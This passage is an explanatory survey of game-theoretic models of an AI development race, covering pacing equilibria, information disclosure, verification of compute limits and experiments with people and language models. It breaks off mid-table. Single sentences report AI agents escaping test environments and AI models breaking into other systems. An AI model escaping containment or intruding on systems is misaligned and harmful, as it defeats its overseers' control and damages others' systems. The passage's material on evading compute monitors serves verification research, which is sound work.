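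Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows down as well, it recovers (1 − g)β, so joint restraint costs it only (1 − g)(α − β). These two costs are the cutoffs between three regimes:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot settle into permanent joint pacing.
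- If it is between the two costs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The hazard here is a kind of average. Danger increases as racing firms move away from the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising hazard.

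In their example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3 per period. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's initial rate of profit. If both firms pace forever from the threshold, their profits grow at 0.5 and each gets 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both race, their profits grow at 1 but may end at any time, so each gets 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448.

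Suppose one firm leads by 0.1 and its rival always races. If the leader slows to the threshold speed, the rival catches up in 0.2 periods. During that time there is no danger, and the leader's profits stay level because its progress and its rival's cancel out. This safe interval is worth 0.1504 to the leader. Both firms then race, which is worth 0.3448 at that point, or 0.1892 after discounting. Slowing therefore gives the leader 0.3396 in total, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing immediately, so it races. Both firms would prefer the 0.4 they would get from pacing together.

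The same calculation for a lower and a higher hazard shows how the regimes change.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader slows alone, then both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.379 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.340 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.1 | 0.400 | 0.323 | 0.327 | Pacing |

At 1.1, even a short period of safety is worth more to the leader than its lead. Danger therefore restrains these firms, even though they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to the public. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. If g rose to three quarters, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5.

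Restraint can come too late, however, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause. With the hazard at 0.9, two evenly matched firms would both prefer to pause together at the threshold, but once they are about 0.65 above it, they do better to keep racing. Firms that race from the threshold reach that point in 1.3 periods.

Danger also shortens the race in *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), where a firm that stops can never restart and existing systems pose no further threat. In one of its examples, two firms advance for at most 3.5 periods when each can see whether the other has stopped. Doubling the hazard cuts this limit to 1.7. A firm in this example is willing to stop first because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

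### How much danger one more racer adds

The results of Tan and of Fudenberg and Koh are consistent once we consider how much a player's own racing adds to the total risk of disaster. Suppose racing raises a player's payoff by 20 whatever its rival does, and a disaster lowers each player's payoff by 300. Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 20/300, or about 6.7 percentage points, to the risk. The table shows one player's payoffs at different levels of risk.

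| Chance of disaster with no, one and two racers | Rival paces: pace / race | Rival races: pace / race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20 and 20% | 0 / −40 | −60 / −40 | Coordination game |
| 0, 20 and 30% | 0 / −40 | −60 / −70 | Pace whatever the rival does |
| 0, 5 and 10% | 0 / 5 | −15 / −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In Tan's case, the risks are 0, 20 and 20 percent. The second racer adds no risk, so a player should race if its rival does. Multiplying the loss by ten would not change that, but players would need less trust in each other to pace. If a disaster means a loss of 300, a player should pace when it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to pace. If the loss is 3,000, a chance of one in thirty is enough. A larger catastrophe therefore encourages restraint even here, unless players are practically certain that their rivals will race.

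If the risk of catastrophe is 0 percent when neither player races, 20 percent when one does and 30 percent when both do, the second racer adds 10 percentage points. That added risk lowers its expected payoff by 30, while racing gains it only 20, so it should pace even if its rival races, and neither player needs to trust the other.

The models in earlier sections differ on this. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on whether the winner raced. The risk is 15 percent if two equal states both race and falls to 12.3 percent if only one does, because the state that paces sometimes wins. The second racer adds only 2.7 points, which is why a state must fear catastrophe so much more before it will pause alone.

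Gan assumes that every lab's most advanced system adds its own hazard. If restrained labs added none, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe with three racing labs would fall to 60 percent with two and 37 percent with one. The third lab would therefore add 15 points by racing, yet it might still race. Suppose each lab's business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3. A lab that races against two others has a 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, in which case it keeps its business and has a one-in-three chance of the prize, worth 2 in total. Its expected payoff is 0.5. If it holds back so far that it cannot win, it has a 40 percent chance of keeping its business, for an expected payoff of 0.4. Restraint is the better choice only if the lab's leaders also count the catastrophe itself as a loss of more than about 0.7.

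A player's decision to race can change what its rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that speeds up may provoke its rival into racing too, so it has to consider the danger of both firms racing. Gan finds that rivals do not always follow a lab that slows down slightly. With two labs, the rival also slows down. With four, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than eight times each lab's business, and they speed up if it is worth less.

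### Which case fits AGI

Whether a shared catastrophe restrains the racers probably depends on the kind of catastrophe. If the main danger is that the most capable system improves itself beyond anyone's control, a lab slightly behind adds little danger, since the leader will reach the dangerous point first. Fudenberg and Koh assume this by making the hazard depend only on the leader's capability. A close rival could still add danger by making the leader hurry, but in their model a racing leader is already going as fast as it can.

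Other dangers grow with each additional racer, including most of the routes to catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. Each lab trains and secures its own models, and can lose control of them regardless of what other labs do. OpenAI's models broke into other systems in 2026, and caution at another lab would not have prevented it. More developers also mean more systems for thieves to steal. A war over AGI is more likely when two governments are racing and each fears that the other will win.

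Even when the racers' dangers are independent, they deter each new entrant less as the number of racers grows. If each racer has a separate 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 20 percent with one racer and 36 percent with two. The fifth racer adds 8.2 percentage points and the sixth adds 6.6, just below the 6.7 that would deter it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and they warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome. But few of those programmes could have competed with today's leading labs, so far fewer racers matter.

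Between two leading labs, or between the United States and China, the second racer probably adds some danger, but less than the first. Nobody has measured how much. When the possible loss is human extinction, even a small added risk may be enough to deter a player. A player who considers extinction a hundred times as bad as the gain from racing is good should hold back if its own racing adds more than one percentage point to the risk of extinction. The catastrophe would deter nobody only if each player's contribution to the risk were almost exactly zero, which is plausible for a lab far behind the leaders but much less so for one of the leaders.

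Industry leaders have described their position as a coordination game. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Dario Amodei agreed. A leader who believed that another racer added substantial danger would have reason to pause even if competitors did not. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic later that year were too brief to show that either company believes this.

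### Players who discount the danger or put winning first

In the RAND model, a country that sees little danger races, and its more worried rival then does better to race as well. That changes if a second racer adds to the danger. When the risk is 0 percent with no racers, 20 percent with one and 30 percent with two, the worried rival holds back. This keeps the risk at 20 percent but can't remove the danger that the other country creates.

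*Racing to Ruin* considers the related worry that a rival may be a type that never stops racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that every equilibrium ends in disaster when firms have little confidence that their rival is rational. With moderate confidence, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria. With high confidence, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A lack of trust alone is enough to ruin the firms in this version, since they would gain by stopping together from the start.

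A player may also understand the danger and accept it. If a government considers defeat and catastrophe equally bad, it cares only about its chance of winning and surviving. Suppose two equal rivals each have a 50 percent chance of winning, but a player that races while its rival paces has an 80 percent chance. The risks of catastrophe are 0, 20 and 30 percent, as in the case where restraint was the better choice against any rival.

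| Chance of winning and surviving | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 50% | 16% |
| **Race** | 64% | 35% |

The government now races whatever its rival does, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival held back, it would do the same only if racing alone carried a risk of catastrophe above 37.5 percent. If its rival raced, it would hold back only if the risk with both racing exceeded 68 percent. A shared catastrophe therefore deters such a government only if the risk is far above the usual forecasts.

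Donald Trump talks as if he might be this kind of player. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes him as saying in July that America's goal must be "to dominate the future". But someone who doubts the danger, as Trump says he does, could talk the same way without valuing victory above survival. Evidence of danger might persuade a doubter, but a president who considers defeat as bad as extinction would need some assurance that slowing down would not mean defeat.

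## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes the race safer

To confirm that a rival has slowed down, a competitor must learn something about the rival's work, and models differ on whether such knowledge makes a race safer. In an early model of an AI race, teams that know one another's strength often take more risks than teams that don't. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint is usually easier to sustain when each competitor can quickly find out what the other is doing.

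### Three levels of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

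A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care which team builds it, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so ability matters more than risk-taking when μ is large.

Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows any team's capability, even its own. Each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/2, so each team chooses s = μ/(2e), or complete safety if that is more than 1.

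If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, a strong team gains less from taking risks because it will probably win anyway. Suppose both teams set their safety at kx. Cutting safety by ε then lets a team beat rivals that are up to ε/(1 − k) more capable. The gain from this cut equals the added risk when ek = 1 − k, so each team's safety level is s = x/(1 + e), again capped at 1.

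In the final case, both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If the follower concedes, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore concedes as long as es is no more than Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without being overtaken.

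Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the chance of disaster with two teams:

- No information: 1 − μ/(2e), or zero once μ reaches 2e.
- Private information: 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) if μ is below 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3μ²) otherwise.
- Public information: 1 − μ/(3e) if μ is below e, and e/μ − e²/(3μ²) otherwise.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
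| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Public information can make the race safer or more dangerous, as two examples with e = 1 and μ = 4 show. Teams with capabilities of 3 and 2.8 both take full precautions if each knows only its own capability. If they learn that they are 0.2 apart, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Public information helps when the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.3. If the stronger team knows only its own capability, it worries that it is behind and accepts a 25 percent risk of disaster, but it takes no risk once it learns how far ahead it is.

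Public information is more dangerous when μ is large because close races are then more common than races between two weak teams. When μ is 4, two teams are within 1 of each other 44 percent of the time, and both are below 2 25 percent of the time. When μ is 8, the figures are 23 and 6 percent.

More teams usually increase the risk. With e at 1 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 20 percent with no information, from 8 to 33 percent with private information, and from 23 to 45 percent with public information. The exception occurs with private information when μ is high enough, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win against many others.

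Complete ignorance is the safest case throughout. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build. Labs now test each new model against their rivals' models, so complete ignorance describes them poorly, and the comparison between private and public information matters more.

### How much a small lead is worth

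In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level, but a lead only improves its odds of winning, by an amount that depends on the race's decisiveness, m. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 20.

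Ignorance is again at least as safe as private information. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on decisiveness (m). In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

The reversal comes from how rivals behave when they know they are close. Suppose two equal states have safety level s, and m is the decisiveness. If one state cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning is better than losing by s times the enmity. The cut also adds ε/2 in risk. Each state therefore chooses s = 2/(m × enmity). When decisiveness falls, such states quickly become more careful, because cutting corners no longer gives them much of an advantage. States that know only their own strength adjust more slowly.

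Solving the model with public information and an enmity of 0.9 gives these chances of disaster:

| Decisiveness | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.5 | Leader ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 17% | 9% |
| 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 53% | 9% |

Decisiveness makes close races much more dangerous but hardly affects a race in which one state leads by 1, which is the most ground it could lose by taking full precautions. The leader can then be careful without falling behind, and most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the reckless laggard wins.

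*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, complicates this result by looking at when a state deploys a risky technology. A laggard that is moderately hostile or not very capable waits until it has caught up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A state that strongly fears defeat may gamble because it is far behind, so learning the size of the gap would not necessarily make it more cautious.

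Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast the remaining work, and they made the project secret and became more willing to take risks. This suggests disclosing capabilities early, when extra effort has an uncertain effect, and being more guarded near the finish. If developers can now reach AGI mainly by spending more on methods they already understand, the race is in the phase where publishing exact capabilities is most dangerous.

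The paper's other historical cases fit the model more loosely. The United States sped up after the launch of Sputnik revealed a close race in space, though injured prestige could explain that just as well. It also built missiles rapidly in the late 1950s because it believed Soviet boasts. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. Credible disclosure might have prevented that build-up, but the Soviet Union wanted to seem stronger than it was.

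The model also covers the case where the loser's precautions affect the danger, for example because both states run risky tests. Both states then become less careful, because the winner determines only part of the risk instead of all of it, so its own caution protects it less. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that a racer holds back when its own racing adds to the danger, because here the total responsibility is divided between the two states.

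### Hidden models and the lag before discovery

Frontier labs usually have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add this gap to their model of two firms that can race or keep to a safe pace. A new AI model stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, and starts to affect profits and danger when it becomes public. A firm that starts racing can therefore build a lead before its rival knows to respond.

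The effect of the lag depends on how high the hazard is. When the hazard is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing even with the shortest lag. When the hazard is high, they can sustain pacing with any lag, because racing is unattractive even without the threat of a response. In between, they can sustain it only if the lag, L, is below a limit, L*.

The earlier example, with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, shows how to find the limit. A firm that keeps to the safe pace gets 0.4. If the hazard is 0.9, a firm that cheats gets

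0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4L).

Cheating yields 0.345 if it is discovered immediately, 0.377 if it is discovered after 0.25 periods, and 0.410 if it is discovered after 1 period. The last figure is more than pacing yields. Cheating and pacing yield the same amount when the lag is about 0.61 periods.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 periods |
| 0.75 | 0.27 periods |
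| 0.9 | 0.61 periods |
| 1.1 | No limit |

A less dangerous technology therefore needs faster disclosure, since a side that cheats has less to fear from the race that follows. The periods have no fixed calendar length, so a regulator cannot use the table to decide how many weeks to allow. Even a very short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

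Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside a lab could shorten the lag. This is some reason to value Amodei's September 2026 promise to admit such evaluators to Anthropic. The model probably understates their value, because in the model, a hidden system is harmless until its release, but the AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 did damage without a public launch.

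*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a random delay. In one of their examples, racing forever can be self-enforcing if the average delay is longer than 15 periods. If the average delay is shorter, two firms that trust each other's rationality always stop eventually, though each would prefer the other to stop first.

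When trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could break an agreement that a large improvement would strengthen. Suppose each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, but catastrophe is likely enough that stopping is still worth considering. If news about a rival takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, the firms can stop together on an agreed date, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither ever does. If it takes less than 0.6 periods, a firm can risk stopping first because a rational rival will follow quickly.

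### Knowing who is ahead and knowing who is cheating

These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. study what happens when a team learns how capable its rival is. In their models, each team chooses its safety level once, so nobody can make a promise or punish a breach. Learning a rival's capability therefore changes only how much a team can gain by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm learns whether its rival has kept to the pace or stopped, and can respond. Cheating then brings no lasting advantage, which makes restraint worthwhile.

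A public benchmark score shows rivals how capable a lab's model is but reveals little about how the lab is developing its next one. An inspector who reports only that a lab has stayed within an agreed limit can assure rivals that it is complying without revealing its exact position. Rivals always learn something about that position, because the limit caps what a compliant lab could have achieved. Even so, this suggests that an agreement should have inspectors publish whether labs comply and keep the detailed measurements private.

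This matters most when an agreement has kept rivals level. If the agreement then collapses and both sides know they are equal, they are in the most dangerous column of the table for states above. Secrecy about capability would make the collapse less dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues mention that it can also make trust harder to build.

Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022) argues that each member of the nuclear non-proliferation regime is willing to comply only as long as others do, and is often unsure whether they are. The regime's track record gradually reduces that doubt. An AI agreement would start without a track record, so it would have to rely more on inspection in its first years.

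### How much detection can replace trust

In the RAND model, a country with a racing edge of 16 should pace if its confidence that its rival will pace is at least 16 divided by the shared cost of racing, c. Suppose each country now has a probability q of catching a cheat in time and racing too, which removes the cheat's head start. The cheat keeps its edge only when nobody catches it, so the required confidence falls to

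16 × (1 − q)/c.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Confidence needed if c = 10 | Confidence needed if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No confidence is enough | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 16% | 8% |

When c is 10, cheating on a rival that paces yields 66 if it goes undetected and 50 if it is detected, compared with 60 for pacing. The chance of detection must therefore be at least 37.5 percent for any agreement to hold. This minimum rises with the size of the prize, and reaches 75 percent if fear of subjugation raises the racing edge to 40.

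Detecting a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of noticing a violation each week, they will catch in time 65 percent of cheats who need ten weeks to gain a decisive lead, but only 19 percent of those who need two. To catch 37.5 percent within two weeks, they would need a weekly chance of about 21 percent. AI that speeds up AI research would shorten the time a cheat needs, so an inspection system that works today could become too slow even if its weekly chance of detection stayed the same.

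### What inspectors could check

An agreement to limit training would have to make three things observable: where the existing AI chips are, where new ones go, and what the chips at declared sites are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals on these points. It finds that the proposals focus more on declared sites than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones, although hidden chips are the hardest part of the problem.

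New chips are the easiest to track. A single company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the required lithography machines. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to its data centre, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Building a secret factory for such chips is not feasible today, but it could become feasible if dangerous systems needed fewer or simpler chips.

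Inspectors at declared sites could combine cameras, visits, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of selected training work. If they were still in doubt, they could have the site's power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough in principle, but they leave out the legal and commercial obstacles and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

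Power meters are among the more promising tools because they reveal little about the model itself. Training a large model on many chips produces a repeating pattern in a data centre's electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, test a method that looks for this pattern. In simulations, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it detects at least 96 percent of training runs that an operator declares as inference (running a finished model) but does not otherwise disguise. The method needs only two meter readings a second.

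The operator can disguise the pattern by varying how much work each step does. The strongest version of this trick hides training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the method still catches at least 87 percent of such runs over a day. In small-scale training experiments, the trick also required roughly two to almost four times as much computing power for the same result. A daily detection rate of 87 percent would be more than enough for the agreement in the table above. But that rate comes from simulated data centres and applies only to sites that have a meter.

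Other tools are at an earlier stage:

- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in a single Nvidia H200 card on a test bench, a long way from a working data centre.
- *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) offers a classifier that searches hardware readings for signs of training, and describes it as the state of the art.
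- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would record the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that neither country has to trust the other's chips. It does not try to find undeclared clusters.
- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cryptographic proofs of training as still requiring research and development. It also describes a tamper-proof companion chip that would log how much computing an AI chip does and destroy its own secrets if someone opened it.

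None of these tools helps if a country trains its model somewhere they aren't used. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which public sources link 15.7 million to an owner. Many of the other 4.5 million are probably traceable, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project estimates that two cooperating governments could trace 98.5 percent of chips, which would leave about 300,000. Governments that open their sales records should be able to trace more chips than outside researchers can, but nobody has tried it.

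Satellites can usually find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it needs about 10 megawatts and has unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. If a government hides a site, inspectors cannot rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

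How much a hidden site matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Four of the proposals ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each hidden chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak, a secret run would reach those limits in the following times:

| Limit on a training run | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
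|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 10 months |

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have months or years to find the site if the limit were 10²⁷, but days at most if it were 10²⁴. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous system needs, so the limit would have to fall over time, making detection harder each time.

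Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verifying many kinds of agreement is likely to be feasible, even if governments need it very soon, but would take substantial political will and some participation by the countries under inspection. That conclusion is plausible for a limit on very large training runs. The American and Chinese governments would first have to agree to such a limit, and their talks in 2026 did not produce one.

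A slower pace of development is harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. A lab could obey the ban and still race by using thousands of copies of its current model to do research, which a power meter would correctly record as inference. Chip counts would not reveal a new algorithm either. Evaluators would need to see the lab's research plans and test its internal models to detect this, and rivals have the most reason to keep that information from one another.

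## How people and AI models behave in experimental races

Most models of the race assume that players identify and choose the option with the highest payoff. Real players may not, and few researchers have tested how people behave in an AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid pairs of people to compete online as rival technology companies.

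### A race between two invented companies

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

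Each Unsafe choice added to a risk that took effect only at the end of the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the pair's group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk. A setback wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race, while the loser kept its earnings.

The table gives a player's expected earnings if both players stick to one choice throughout.

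| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, this is a coordination game, since each player does best by matching the other. At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both players earn slightly more when both choose it than when both choose Safe. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma if the maximum risk were between about 13 and 51 percent, but no group played in that range.

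Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe choices, which made a little risk-taking very attractive. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, that choice carries a 6.7 percent risk of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 103.

### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered their main predictions, recording them before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected that people's general attitude to risk, measured before the race by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often those people chose Unsafe.

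Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. Their choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour in the race either.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. This could mean that people respond to risk when the difference is large enough. But South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Once the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe is no longer statistically significant.

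### Responding to a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In a simple version of the analysis, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have a 70 percent chance after the rival chose Unsafe.

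Some of this may reflect the players' own taste for risk rather than a response to the rival. If two people both like taking risks, one's Unsafe choice will often follow the other's, even if neither is paying attention. The preregistered statistical method allows for such differences between pairs, and it finds a weaker link. For players who have just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raises a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 57 percent, compared with 65 percent in the main analysis. The weaker result narrowly misses statistical significance.

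The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's chance of choosing Unsafe, for example from 50 percent to about 43 percent. This result is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. In contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Unsafe choices also put players ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of leading from the habits that produced the lead.

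People who began with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later (57 percent compared with 50 percent). That link also weakens when the analysis includes the rival's moves and the state of the race. Even the fullest analysis leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these patterns as associations, not proof that one move causes the next. An experiment could test for causation by pairing people with a computer that chooses Safe or Unsafe at random.

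### A model fitted afterwards

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, a type that Han and others had already used to study regulation. Its players follow one of four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

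Players occasionally compare their earnings with another player's and may switch to that player's strategy. If they pay close attention to earnings, Always Unsafe spreads when the maximum risk is 10 percent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe spreads at 60 percent, and Conditionally Safe takes over at 90 percent. Always Safe never lasts, because a rival can beat it with one Unsafe move.

Conditionally Safe succeeds at 90 percent risk because, when the risk is high enough, a company can expect to earn more by letting its rival win than by tying. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, Conditionally Safe falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up. It therefore finishes second, avoids the setback and expects to earn 16.6 units, while Always Unsafe would tie and expect only 6.8.

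This version of the model predicts that Unsafe choices fall from 98 percent to 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, but among real players they did not fall. The model comes close to the data only when its players almost ignore earnings. In the best-fitting version, a player who sees a strategy earning 10 units more switches to it 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a strategy that earns the same. The four strategies are compatible with what people did, but the fit is weak evidence for them because many other strategies would also be compatible.

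### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against copies of itself. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Five of the seven come from their makers' cheaper lines. The table compares how often five of the models chose Unsafe with the results for people and the evolutionary model.

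| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Evolutionary model, close attention to earnings | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models took more risks than people did, but they also cut back more as the danger rose. GPT-5.4-nano's averages were close to people's. In the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people.

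Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. It chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time on average, which implies that it also nearly always chose Safe at 60 percent. If so, its copies made the choice that earns more when both players make it at each risk level. Coordinating this way is easier for a model facing its own copy than for rival companies, because two copies given the same information tend to make the same choice.

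Each model's play varied much less than people's did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three, all with mostly Safe choices. Claude Opus 5 used only two. A simulation that replaced human players with copies of one model would therefore miss most of the ways people play, even if its average matched theirs.

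When a prompt described the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk instead of highly cautious, the AI models' share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's average share stayed between 49 and 62 percent, whichever gamble they had chosen beforehand. A company that left such decisions to AI agents could therefore make them compete recklessly or carefully by changing a sentence in the prompt.

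Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models.

| Share of Unsafe choices | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
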